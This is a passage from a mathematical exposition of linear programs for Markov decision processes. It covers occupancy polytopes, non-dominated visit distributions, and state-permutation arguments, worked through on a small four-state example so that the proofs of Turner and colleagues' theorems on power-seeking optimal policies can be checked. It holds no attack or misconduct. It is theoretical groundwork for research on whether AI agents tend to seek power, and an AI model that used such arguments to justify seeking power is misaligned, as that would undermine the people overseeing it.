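A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Finding an optimal policy can be written as a linear program in two ways. The variables are the values of states in the value program and the discounted counts of state-action pairs in the occupancy program. Someone checking the proofs mostly needs the occupancy program, because its feasible set contains the discounted counts for every policy the agent can follow from the start state, and the members of F(s) come from the corners of that set.

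Both programs need a reward function and a fixed discount rate. This example uses γ = 1/2, a start in state 0, and the rewards R(0) = 0, R(l) = 2, R(h) = 1 and R(y) = 4. The three visit distributions from state 0 have values 2 for going left, 1 for going right and staying in h, and 2.5 for going right and moving on to y. Both programs should give the largest of these values, 2.5.

### The value program

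Assign a number v(s) to every state, and require for every state s and every action a available there that

v(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, so the sum is the expected value of v at the next state. The value program minimizes v at the starting state subject to these inequalities.

The minimum of v(start) is the optimal value of the start state. For any policy, applying the inequality to the action it takes at each of the first n steps shows that v(start) is at least the expected discounted reward of those steps plus γⁿ times an expected value of v. The last term shrinks to 0 as n grows, so v(start) is at least the value of the policy. This holds for every policy, so no feasible v(start) is below the optimal value. The optimal values are feasible because, by the Bellman equation, each state's optimal value equals the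 largest right-hand side over its actions.

In the example there are six inequalities.

| State and action | Inequality at γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0, left | v(0) ≥ v(l)/2 |
| 0, right | v(0) ≥ v(h)/2 |
| l, stay | v(l) ≥ 2 + v(l)/2 |
| h, stay | v(h) ≥ 1 + v(h)/2 |
| h, move | v(h) ≥ 1 + v(y)/2 |
| y, stay | v(y) ≥ 4 + v(y)/2 |

The constraints are easiest to solve backwards. The last line gives v(y) ≥ 8, so v(h) ≥ 5 and v(0) ≥ 2.5. The line for l gives v(l) ≥ 4, which only requires v(0) ≥ 2, so the smallest possible v(0) is 2.5, as expected.

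The solution is not unique, though. With v(0) = 2.5, v(l) can be anything from 4 to 5, because the optimal path never visits l and v(l) is not in the objective. This can mislead someone who reads off a policy by picking the action with the largest right-hand side. If the solver returns v(l) = 5, left and right both appear to be worth 2.5, although left is worth only 2. Minimising a weighted sum of v over all states, with every weight positive, fixes this. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) notes that the solution is then the optimal value function whatever the weights are. In the example, minimising v(0) + v(l) + v(h) + v(y) gives v(l) = 4.

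### Deriving the occupancy program

Suppose we want to prove that v(0) cannot be smaller than 2.5 without solving the value program. We can multiply each inequality by a number x(s, a) ≥ 0 and add them up:

Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) [v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) v(s′)] ≥ Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) R(s)

On the left, each v(s) appears once for every action in s and once for every way of entering s. Its total coefficient is

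Σ_a x(s, a) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s′, a′, s) x(s′, a′)

If this coefficient is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state, the whole left-hand side reduces to v(start), and the right-hand side is a lower bound on it. So we require, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s, a) = e(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s′, a′, s) x(s′, a′)

where e(s) is 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere. These are the flow constraints. The best lower bound comes from choosing x to maximise Σ x(s, a)R(s) subject to the flow constraints and x ≥ 0. This is the occupancy program, and in the language of linear programming it is the dual of the value program.

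The multipliers are discounted visit counts. The left-hand side of a flow constraint is the total count for a state, and the right-hand side is the state's starting weight plus the discounted inflow. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2008) prove in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming* that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the constraints (with a different scaling). The objective is then the policy's value.

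The two programs have the same optimum. By the derivation, no feasible x gives a total above v(start) for any feasible v. An optimal policy's occupancy measure gives a total equal to the optimal value, which is also the minimum of the value program. The same result follows from the general theorem that a linear program and its dual have equal optima, but we don't need it here.

### Origins and conventions

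Alan Manne published a linear program for Markov decisions with long-run average costs in 1960, and F. d'Epenoux treated the discounted case at about the same time. Later work usually cites Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. For example, *Stochastic Primal-Dual Methods and Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites section 6.9 of the textbook for the equivalence between the Bellman equation and the value program. In *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans rewrote standard algorithms such as policy iteration in terms of visit distributions. They derive the occupancy program with a Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the multipliers times the constraint terms. Setting its gradient with respect to v to zero gives the flow constraints.

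Authors disagree about which program to call the primal. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) says the value program is usually called the primal, while *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (2021) uses that name for the occupancy program. A reader checking a proof can avoid confusion by looking at the program's variables.

The scaling varies too. Wang and colleagues multiply the starting weights by 1−γ, so the occupancy measure sums to 1. In the example, the optimum becomes 1.25 and v(h) stays at 5. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* instead multiplies the rewards in the value inequalities by 1−γ. The optimum is again 1.25, but v(h) drops to 2.5.

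### The feasible set of the example

For the four-state environment at γ = 1/2, the flow constraints are:

- state 0: x(0, left) + x(0, right) = 1
- state l: x(l, stay) = ½x(0, left) + ½x(l, stay)
- state h: x(h, stay) + x(h, move) = ½x(0, right) + ½x(h, stay)
- state y: x(y, stay) = ½x(h, move) + ½x(y, stay)

There are six unknowns and four equations, which leaves two free numbers. Let p = x(0, left) and q = x(h, move). Solving for the others gives x(0, right) = 1 − p, x(l, stay) = p, x(y, stay) = q and x(h, stay) = 1 − p − 2q. The requirement that no entry is negative then comes down to

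p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p + 2q ≤ 1

In the (p, q) plane, this is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, ½). The corners are the occupancy measures of the three courses from state 0.

| Corner (p, q) | Course | Pairs with positive counts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | left, stay in l | (0, left) 1, (l, stay) 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | right, stay in h | (0, right) 1, (h, stay) 1 | 1 |
| (0, ½) | right, move to y, stay | (0, right) 1, (h, move) ½, (y, stay) ½ | 2.5 |

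The total reward at a general point is 2p + (1 − p − q) + 4q = 1 + p + 3q. Since p ≤ 1 − 2q, this is at most 2 + q, and q is at most ½. The maximum is 2.5, at the corner where the agent goes right and moves on.

The derivation also shows how far any other point falls short of the optimum. The gap between v(0) and the total reward is the sum of x(s, a) times the slack in each inequality, the amount by which its left-hand side exceeds its right. With the optimal values v = (2.5, 4, 5, 8), in the order 0, l, h, y, the only slack is 0.5 for going left at 0 and 1.5 for staying in h. Going left therefore loses 1 × 0.5, for a total reward of 2, and staying in h loses 1 × 1.5, for a total reward of 1. If a proposed v and a proposed x are both feasible and every product of x(s, a) and slack is 0, both are optimal. Checking these conditions is a quick way to verify a solver's output.

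In general, adding up the flow constraints gives Σx = 1 + γΣx, so the counts of every feasible x sum to 1/(1−γ). The counts are also nonnegative, so the feasible set is bounded. It is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. The corners move as the discount rate γ changes, and each member of F(s) describes the path of a corner after summing over actions. In the example, the polytope is a triangle for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. With these rewards, the left corner is optimal below γ = 1/3, and the corner for moving on to y is optimal above it. At γ = 1/3, both corners and every point on the edge between them are optimal.

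### Recovering a policy from an occupancy measure

Given a feasible x, let x(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over the actions in s. The policy that produces x takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = x(s, a)/x(s)

For instance, p = 1/2 and q = 1/8 give the following counts at γ = 1/2.

| Pair | x(s, a) | Total for the state | Probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, left | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
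| 0, right | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| l, stay | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| h, stay | 1/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| h, move | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| y, stay | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

The same formula earlier gave a stationary policy with the same counts as a history-dependent one. That argument used only the flow constraints, so every point of the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy.

At the left corner, the totals for h and y are 0, so the formula gives 0/0 for both states. State y has only one action, but at h the policy can choose any action. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* states that a policy produces x if and only if it follows the formula in every state whose total is positive. Where the total is 0, the policy may do anything, because every x(s, a) is 0 and the choice contributes nothing to any flow. Kalagarla and colleagues give the formula for fixed-length episodes without this exception,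 so a checker would have to add it.

The open choice matters for claims about optimal policies because a policy recovered from an optimal x can still make a bad choice at h, which makes it suboptimal from at least one state, as with the two left-going policies compared earlier.

### Why deterministic policies are the corners

A corner of the polytope is a point that is not a weighted average, with positive weights, of two other points in it. The corners are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary deterministic policies.

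The occupancy measure x of a deterministic policy is a corner of the feasible set. If x is a weighted average of two feasible points x′ and x″, with positive weights, then x′ and x″ are 0 wherever x is 0, because no entry can be negative. So x′ and x″ are nonzero only for actions that the policy takes, and their state totals must solve f = e_s + γTf for the policy's matrix T. This equation has only one solution, so x′ and x″ both equal x.

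For the converse, take a feasible x that no deterministic policy produces. Its recovered policy must randomise in some state z that it visits, since we could otherwise fill in the unvisited states with single actions and get a deterministic policy. Let a be one of the actions it takes in z. Now compare two policies that differ from it only in z. One always takes a there. The other never takes a, and divides its choices among the remaining actions in their original proportions. The calculation used earlier to remove randomisation from one state also works for counts of pairs, and it gives

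x = w x_a + (1−w) x_b

where x_a and x_b are the occupancy measures of these two policies. The weight w is strictly between 0 and 1, because a return to z takes at least one step and so has a discount factor of at most γ. The two measures differ, since both policies reach z but only one ever takes a there. So x is not a corner.

If every state has positive starting weight, a counting argument gives a shorter proof. A corner of a set defined by |S| linear equations and nonnegativity has at most |S| positive entries. Each state's entries sum to at least its starting weight, so each state has at least one positive entry. Each state therefore has exactly one, which means the policy takes a single action there. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, use a similar count for processes with a fixed number of steps where every policy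 can reach every state at every step. For other processes, they change the transition probabilities slightly so that every state becomes reachable, apply the count, and let the change shrink to zero.

### Four policies and three corners

The example has four deterministic policies but only three corners, because the two policies that go left differ only at h, which they never reach, and so have the same occupancy measure. Mifrani and Noll prove that, for any fixed number of steps, policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same occupancy measure, and that the number of corners equals the number of deterministic policies, counting such duplicates once.

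The missing corner reappears if the agent may start anywhere. Suppose each of the four states has starting weight 1/4. The constraint for state 0 becomes x(0, left) + x(0, right) = 1/4, and the others gain a term of 1/4 on the right. With p and q defined as before, the feasible set is

0 ≤ p ≤ 1/4, q ≥ 0, p + 2q ≤ 3/4

This is a quadrilateral.

| Choice at 0 | Choice at h | Corner (p, q), start in 0 | Corner (p, q), equal starting weights |
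|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay | (1, 0) | (1/4, 0) |
| left | move | (1, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| right | stay | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| right | move | (0, 1/2) | (0, 3/8) |

If we instead give l, h and y a small weight ε each and give state 0 the rest, the corners for the two left-going policies are (1−3ε, 0) and (1−3ε, ε). The edge between them has length ε, so as ε goes to 0, the edge shrinks to a point and the quadrilateral becomes the triangle.

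Many papers assume a positive starting weight on every state. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) describes this assumption as common and points out that every policy then visits every state. The assumption also removes the 0/0 cases, makes the solution of the value program unique and gives each deterministic policy its own corner. But each set F(s) in the power-seeking proofs describes futures from the single state s. Before applying a theorem from this literature to F(0), a checker has to make sure that it still holds when three of the four starting weights are 0.

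The merging can also appear in the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The method works with a basis, which is a choice of as many variables as there are equations, with the remaining variables set to 0. Choosing one action per state always gives a feasible basis, so the example has four bases of this kind. Both bases that go left give the corner (1, 0), and the solver can switch between them while staying at that corner.

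Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove for long-run average costs that policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. All three corners of the triangle are neighbours, and the pattern holds here too because the merged left corner includes both the left-going policy that stays in h and the one that moves. The first differs from "right, stay" only at 0, and the second differs from "right, move" only at 0.

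### From state-action pairs to states

Summing over the actions in each state turns an occupancy measure x into a visit distribution f, with f(s) = Σ_a x(s, a). This linear map projects six numbers to four in the example. The three corners become (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, ½, ½), which are the members of F(0) at γ = 1/2. The map loses no information here, because we can read p from the entry for l and q from the entry for y.

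In general, the projection can lose information, because a corner of the occupancy polytope can land in the middle of an edge or in the interior of the projected set. But every corner of the projected set comes from a corner of the polytope. If x projects to a corner f, then x is a weighted average of polytope corners, with positive weights, and their projections average to f. Since f is a corner, each of those projections must equal f. For a process with several cost functions, Luo and Pappas prove that every corner of the set of long-run average cost vectors comes from a corner of the occupancy polytope, and they remark that the converse may not hold.

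We can see a corner disappear by adding one action to the example. Let y have a second action, "return", which leads back to h. There are now eight deterministic policies and seven state-action pairs. The four flow constraints leave three free numbers, and the occupancy polytope is a tetrahedron. Its new corner belongs to the policy that goes right and then alternates between h and y forever. By the earlier formula for loops, its visit distribution is

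(1, 0, γ/(1−γ²), γ²/(1−γ²))

At γ = 1/2 this is (1, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which is a weighted average of two other members of F(0):

(1, 0, 2/3, 1/3) = 1/3 × (1, 0, 1, 0) + 2/3 × (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2)

For other discount rates, the weights are γ/(1+γ) on staying in h and 1/(1+γ) on settling in y. The projected set is still the original triangle, and the point for alternating lies on one of its edges.

The average has the same state totals as alternating but different counts for the actions.

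| Pair | Alternate between h and y | Average of staying in h and settling in y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, right | 1 | 1 |
| h, stay | 0 | 1/3 |
| h, move | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| y, stay | 0 | 1/3 |
| y, return | 1/3 | 0 |

### Rewards on states and rewards on actions

A reward function on states gives both columns of this table the same value. With the rewards used here, alternating has value 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, which equals 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2.5. Because its visit distribution is an average of two others, alternating can tie for best under some state rewards but is never the only optimal policy.

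A reward on actions can separate the two columns. If the agent gets 1 each time it takes "return" and 0 otherwise, alternating has value 1/3 and every other corner has value 0, so alternating is uniquely optimal. For any corner of any occupancy polytope, a reward of −1 on each pair with a count of 0 at that corner, and 0 on every other pair, makes that corner uniquely optimal. The corner has value 0. By the proof above, only one feasible point puts all its weight on the policy's own actions, so any other feasible x puts some weight on a penalised pair and has negative value.

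Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so they can discard visit distributions such as the one for alternating before they compare options. If rewards could depend on actions, every corner would be the unique optimum for some reward function, so none could be discarded on these grounds. A modeller could reward the return trip within their framework by adding a state that the agent passes through on its way from y to h. This would change the environment and its F(0), so the checker would have to redo the comparison.

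*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which limiting where rewards can go has a similar effect. A designer tries to steer an agent through a four-by-four grid by adding a reward to a single cell. Two routes pass through that cell and end at the same goal, so they earn the same amount however large the added reward is. Neither route can therefore be the agent's only best response, even though the routes visit different cells.

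## Removing visit distributions that no reward function prefers

Adding the action "return" at y gave F(0) a fourth member, which alternates between h and y. It can tie for best but is never the only best member. The power-seeking proofs discard such members, so a checker must identify them and confirm that discarding them is safe.

### The definition

Turner and colleagues call a member f of F(s) non-dominated if some reward function r and some discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy

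f(γ)·r > g(γ)·r for every other member g of F(s)

The inequality is strict, so f has to be the unique best. r can be any list of real numbers. In the paper, F_nd(s) is the set of non-dominated members, and the rest are called dominated. Turner notes in the thesis that if F(s) has only one or two members, all of them are non-dominated.

A visit distribution can be dominated even if no single rival does at least as well under every reward function. For example, alternating is worth more than staying in h whenever R(y) > R(h), and more than settling in y whenever R(h) > R(y), so we can't rule it out by comparing it with one rival at a time. We can rule it out by considering both rivals together, because under every reward function at least one of them does at least as well as alternating.

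The term "nondominated" has another meaning in work on planning with uncertain rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, study a designer who knows only that the reward function belongs to some set. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the set. They use these policies to compute the minimax-regret policy, the one whose worst shortfall from the optimum is smallest.

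Their definition keeps a policy even if it only ties for optimal under some reward function in their set. If the set includes the reward function that is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal for it and they would discard nothing. But a smaller set can exclude policies that Turner and colleagues count as non-dominated. If the designer knows that R(l) is the largest reward, only going left is ever optimal from state 0, although staying in h and settling in y are still non-dominated in Turner and colleagues' sense. The power-seeking definition is therefore stricter when both definitions use the same reward functions, but a checker can't apply results from one literature to the other without comparing the sets.

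### Non-dominated members are corners

At a fixed discount rate, the members of F(s) are finitely many points. The non-dominated ones are exactly the corners of their convex hull.

Suppose f is the unique best member for r. Every other point of the hull is a weighted average that puts some weight on members other than f, so its value is below f·r. Any average of two such points also has a value below f·r, so f can't be such an average and is therefore a corner of the hull.

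Now suppose f is a corner. It lies outside the convex hull of the other members, since otherwise it would be a weighted average of them. Let p be the point of that smaller hull closest to f, and take r = f − p as the reward function. For any point q in the smaller hull, (q − p)·(f − p) is at most 0, because otherwise a small step from p towards q would bring us closer to f. So

f·r − q·r = (f − p)·(f − p) − (q − p)·(f − p) ≥ |f − p|² > 0

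and f is the unique best member for r.

The vector for going left at γ = 1/2 is (1, 1, 0, 0), in the state order (0, l, h, y). The closest point in the hull of the other three members is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Subtracting this point from the vector gives the reward function (0, 1, −1/2, −1/2), under which going left has value 1 and each of the others has value −1/2.

These are corners of the hull of visit distributions. The state-action polytope can have more corners, and alternating is one of them.

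### Discarding the rest does not change the optimal value

The optimal value from s is the largest value of any member of F(s). Turner and colleagues prove in Lemma E.10 that, for every reward function, at least one of the best members is non-dominated. Removing the dominated members therefore leaves the optimal value unchanged.

The proof starts with any reward function r and the members that tie for best under it. Each of these beats every remaining member by a positive amount, so a small enough change to r keeps them all ahead. Two different vectors have equal value only for reward functions on a hyperplane, so almost every small change breaks all the ties. After such a change, the unique best member is non-dominated, and it was among those tied for best under r. The maximum over a finite set of vectors therefore equals the maximum over its non-dominated members, which is Corollary E.11.

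If h and y have reward 1, l has reward 0 and γ = 1/2, then staying in h, settling in y and alternating all have value R(0) + 1. Slightly raising R(h) makes staying in h uniquely optimal, and slightly raising R(y) makes settling in y uniquely optimal, but no change to the rewards makes alternating uniquely optimal.

Turner notes that discarding dominated visit distributions never removes a reachable state from consideration. If the agent can reach a state and we reward only that state, the optimal value is positive. Some non-dominated visit distribution must achieve that value, and it can do so only by visiting the state.

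Anyone checking these proofs must track the set in which each vector is dominated. Suppose state 0 in the original example had a third action, "gamble", leading to l or h with probability 1/2 each. The visit distributions for gambling at γ = 1/2 are (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0) if the agent would stay in h and (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it would move on. Each is an average of a distribution for going left and one for going right, so both are dominated in F(0). But if l and h have reward 1 and the other states have reward 0, then gambling, going left and going right all achieve the optimal value of 1, so we would miss an optimal action if we deleted both distributions for gambling.

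In Lemma E.37, Turner and colleagues avoid this mistake by removing dominated members only from F(s), the set that the option has to match, and not from the option's own set. Corollary E.11 also lets us shrink the option's set, but only by removing vectors that are dominated within that set, and neither gambling distribution is dominated there.

### A linear program for the test

To test a member f at a fixed discount rate, we look for the reward function under which f has the largest lead over its closest rival. The unknowns are the reward vector r and the lead t:

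maximise t, subject to

- (f − g)·r ≥ t for every other member g
- −1 ≤ r(s) ≤ 1 for every state s

The bounds on r are necessary because doubling the rewards doubles the lead, so a positive lead could otherwise grow without limit. Setting r and t to 0 satisfies every constraint, so the maximum is never negative. If the maximum is positive, f is non-dominated, and we can confirm this without trusting the solver by computing the dot product of r with each visit distribution.

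If the maximum is 0, the dual program supplies the proof of domination. Give each rival g a weight λ(g) ≥ 0, with the weights summing to 1, and average the constraints:

t ≤ (f − Σ λ(g)g)·r ≤ the sum of the absolute entries of f − Σ λ(g)g

The last step uses the bounds on r. The dual program minimizes this sum over the weights, so its optimum is the L1 distance from f to the convex hull of its rivals. The two programs have the same optimum, so if the largest lead is 0, this distance is also 0 and f equals the weighted average.

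The table gives the results for the variant with "return", at γ = 1/2. R(0) doesn't matter because every member has a 1 in that entry.

| Course from state 0 | Visit distribution | Best rewards for l, h, y | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, −1, −1 | 2 |
| right, stay in h | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −1, 1, −1 | 2/3 |
| right, settle in y | (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2) | −1, −1, 1 | 1/3 |
| right, alternate | (1, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | none gives a lead | 0 |

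For alternating, two of the constraints are enough:

- against staying in h: t ≤ (R(y) − R(h))/3
- against settling in y: t ≤ (R(h) − R(y))/6

Adding 1/3 of the first inequality to 2/3 of the second gives t ≤ 0. The multipliers are the weights from the earlier calculation, in which alternating was 1/3 of staying in h plus 2/3 of settling in y.

A positive lead also means that f stays uniquely best when the rewards change slightly. For example, settling in y is uniquely best for all rewards that differ from −1, −1 and 1 by less than 1/2 in each entry. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove in Proposition E.20 that if a distribution over reward functions covers every list of rewards within some interval, each non-dominated member is uniquely optimal with positive probability.

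The program has to search all rewards between −1 and 1, because checking only the extremes can miss an outcome that some reward prefers. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives an example with outcomes (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), where a weight for each coordinate serves as the reward. If each weight is 1 or −1, then (0, 0) or (0, 4) is always best. But with weights 1 and 0, (1, 2) is best, because it is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.

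### Why the discount rate does not matter

f is non-dominated if it is uniquely best at some discount rate γ. The proofs need it to be uniquely best, for suitable rewards, at every rate strictly between 0 and 1. This can fail with fixed rewards, because the optimal policy may change with γ. Turner and colleagues solve the problem by changing the rewards along with the rate.

Let V(s) be the optimal values for a reward function R at rate γ. For a new rate γ*, Proposition E.30 uses the reward function

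R′(s) = V(s) − γ* max_a E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. Moving the last term to the other side gives V(s) = R′(s) + γ* max_a E[V(s′)], which is the Bellman equation for R′ at rate γ*. That equation has only one solution, so the optimal values for R′ at γ* are the same numbers V(s). In each state, the optimal actions are those that maximise E[V(s′)]. This condition is the same in both problems, so the optimal policies are also the same.

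With the earlier reward function (0, 2, 1, 4), going right and settling in y is optimal at γ = 1/2. At γ = 1/4, going left is optimal, since it is worth about 0.67 compared with 0.58 for settling in y. The table gives the new rewards that the construction produces for γ* = 1/4.

| State | R | Optimal value at γ = 1/2 | Best next value | R′ for γ* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
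| l | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| h | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

At γ = 1/4 with the new rewards, y is worth 6/(1 − 1/4) = 8, h is worth 3 + 8/4 = 5, and going right from 0 is worth 1.25 + 5/4 = 2.5. Going left is worth 1.25 + 4/4 = 2.25, so settling in y is optimal again.

Lemma E.32 applies this to whole sets. If f is uniquely best from s for R at rate γ, then every optimal policy produces f. The optimal policies for R′ at γ* are the same, so they all produce f. If another member g tied with f at γ*, some optimal policy would produce g, which is a contradiction. The printed proof cites Lemma E.1 here, but the last step needs the converse that was also missing from the proof of Lemma E.37, and the same repair works.

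A checker can therefore run the linear program at one convenient rate. For alternating, the weights at γ = 1/2 are enough, without the general formula given earlier. But rounding errors matter more at some rates than at others. The largest lead for settling in y is 2γ³/(1−γ²), which is 1/3 at γ = 1/2 but only about 0.002 at γ = 0.1, small enough that a solver working with rounded numbers could treat it as 0.

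The argument depends on allowing every reward function. If (0, 2, 1, 4) were the only reward function allowed, the nondominated policies in the sense of Regan and Boutilier would go left below γ = 1/3 and right above it. The argument also excludes the endpoints γ = 0 and γ = 1. All members of F(0) coincide, so none is uniquely best, and the limit as γ approaches 1 needs a separate check.

### A test without a list of rivals

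The construction of R′ also leads to a test for non-domination that uses neither a discount rate nor the other members of F(s). A policy's visit distribution from s is non-dominated exactly when we can assign a number v to each state such that, in every state the policy visits, its action gives a higher expected v at the next step than any action with a different next-state distribution.

If such numbers exist, then for any γ, giving each state the reward v(s) − γ max_a E[v(s′)] makes the numbers v the optimal values. In the visited states, only the policy's own actions, or duplicates of them, are then optimal, so its visit distribution is uniquely best. Conversely, if the visit distribution is uniquely best for some reward function, the optimal values for that function can serve as v. If there were a tie in a visited state, the agent could switch actions there and get a different visit distribution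 with the same value.

Without randomness, each comparison is between two next states, so the test asks whether a list of inequalities is consistent.

| Course from state 0 | Required inequalities | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| left | v(l) > v(h) | yes |
| right, stay in h | v(h) > v(l), v(h) > v(y) | yes |
| right, settle in y | v(h) > v(l), v(y) > v(h) | yes |
| right, alternate | v(h) > v(l), v(y) > v(h), v(h) > v(y) | no |

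An agent that alternates between h and y must prefer y when in h and h when in y, and no assignment of values allows both.

When transitions are random, the inequalities involve expected values. A linear program can test them, with one unknown per state and one for the lead. For the gamble, the average of v(l) and v(h) would have to exceed both v(l) and v(h), which is impossible. Turner proves a general version in Lemma F.73 of the thesis, which shows that if an action's next-state distribution is dominated by those of the other actions in that state, then that action leads to dominated visit distributions.

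The inequalities for a later state on the path are among those for the start, so a policy with a non-dominated visit distribution from the start also has a non-dominated one from every state it visits. Turner proves this as Lemma F.71. We can therefore discard alternating from h first, and then every course from 0 that ends in alternating. The converse is false, because gambling and then staying in h is dominated from 0 even though staying is non-dominated from h.

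### The cost of checking a large environment

Testing one policy takes little computation even in a large environment, because it requires at most one inequality per state-action pair. Listing every policy takes far more, since an environment with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰.

Removing dominated visit distributions may not shorten the list. For example, suppose an agent moves through a chain of 20 stages, passing through one of two states at each stage before the routes meet again. This environment has only 61 states but 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Each path is uniquely best when we reward only the states it passes through, so all of their visit distributions are non-dominated. The chain is still easy to analyse, because the choice at one stage doesn't affect the options at the next. Turner proves in the thesis that visit distributions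 factorise at bottlenecks, such as the points where these routes meet.

Turner and colleagues suggest that restricting attention to non-dominated members could speed up the calculation of optimal values for many reward functions. Using their own definition of nondominated policies, Regan and Boutilier found in 2010 that a small subset of these policies could greatly speed up regret calculations and still give close approximations. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they later report that the full set is generally so large that it undermines the advantage, and they add and remove policies as they learn more about the reward function. Such approximations are useful for planning but not for a proof of exact containment, because even a corner very close to the others is uniquely best for some rewards.

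Yang's preprint is about a related problem, in which a planner must reserve a set of first actions, called a menu, before learning the reward weights, and can plan freely afterwards. Yang proves that a menu preserves the optimal value for every linear reward exactly when the continuations of its actions include every corner of the set of achievable totals. The setting is a graph with a fixed number of steps, but the geometric argument also works for visit distributions. In the four-state example, a menu containing only "right" leaves out the corner for going left. At γ = 1/2, with rewards between −1 and 1, this can reduce the achievable value by as much as 2, which is the largest lead in the table above. A menu containing only "left" can also lose 2. Preserving value for every reward function therefore requires both actions, even though right is optimal for most reward functions.

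Yang proves that checking whether a menu is safe is coNP-complete when the input describes the graph but doesn't list its paths, even with two first actions. In the proof, one action can lead to every true-or-false assignment to the variables of a logical formula, and the other leads only to assignments that satisfy the formula. Keeping just the second action is safe exactly when every assignment satisfies the formula. A single assignment that doesn't satisfy it is a short proof that the menu is unsafe, but no general method is known for quickly proving that a menu is safe. An efficient way to check every menu would imply P = NP. Yang's algorithm for finding the smallest safe menu takes time exponential in the number of corners. Even with two features, that number can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

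The hardness result does not transfer directly to the power-seeking theorems, which give every state its own reward. In Yang's graphs, many transitions share a feature, and a reward function can set only one weight per feature. When every state has its own reward and each step leads to a new layer of states, we can reward only the state that follows one first action, making it the only one worth entering. A menu that preserves every optimal value must therefore be able to reach each such state in one step, which is easy to check. Checking can become hard again if a large environment is described by a few features and rewards can depend only on those features. Anyone checking a menu would then also have to reconsider the tests in this section, since they let every state's reward vary separately.

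Checking a large environment with separate state rewards does not require a complete list of non-dominated visit distributions. If a relabelling carries the whole set for one action into the set for another, it carries the non-dominated distributions too. One unmatched non-dominated distribution is enough to show that the larger set contains something extra. In the four-state example, this is the distribution for settling in y, and the ordering v(y) > v(h) > v(l) proves that it is non-dominated.

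## Matching options by permuting states and counting reward functions

In the four-state example, going left has one visit distribution and going right has two, and all three are non-dominated. The next step is to map the left-hand set into the right-hand set by permuting states, then use this mapping to count reward functions.

### Permutations, copies and orbits

A state permutation φ sends each state to a state, and no two states to the same one. Applied to a vector x, it moves the entry for s to the place of φ(s):

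(φ·x)(φ(s)) = x(s)

To permute a set of vectors, we permute each member. A reward function is also a vector with one entry per state, so the same formula permutes rewards. An involution is a permutation that returns every state to where it started when applied twice, so it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the rest unchanged. Swapping l and h is an involution, but sending l to h, h to y and y to l is not.

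A set B contains a copy of a set A if some involution carries every member of A to a member of B. If the members are functions of the discount rate γ, the same involution has to work for every γ. Swapping l and h turns the distribution for going left into the one for going right and staying in h. This works for every γ, so the set for going right contains a copy of the set for going left.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we can get from it by permuting the states, including by permutations that are not involutions. Assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four states gives an orbit of 4! = 24 reward functions. Repeated values make the orbit smaller. A reward function that assigns 1 to one of the four states and 0 to the others has an orbit of only four.

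We permute a distribution over reward functions by drawing a reward function from it and permuting which state gets which reward. The distribution's orbit is the set of distributions we can get this way. If the rewards of the states are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member.

Now let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward distribution D, such as the probabilities that right and left are optimal. Turner and colleagues say that f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if, in every orbit,

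number of members with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of members with f₁ < f₂

A single reward function counts as a distribution that always returns it, so each action's probability of being optimal is 0 or 1. Such a member favours right if right is optimal and left is not, and it counts for neither side if both or neither are optimal.

The definition uses a weak inequality, so equal counts satisfy it. One example has γ = 1/2, a reward of 0 on one state, and a reward of 1 on the other three. Right is better if the 0 is on l, left is better if it is on h, and the actions tie in the other two cases, so the count is 1 to 1.

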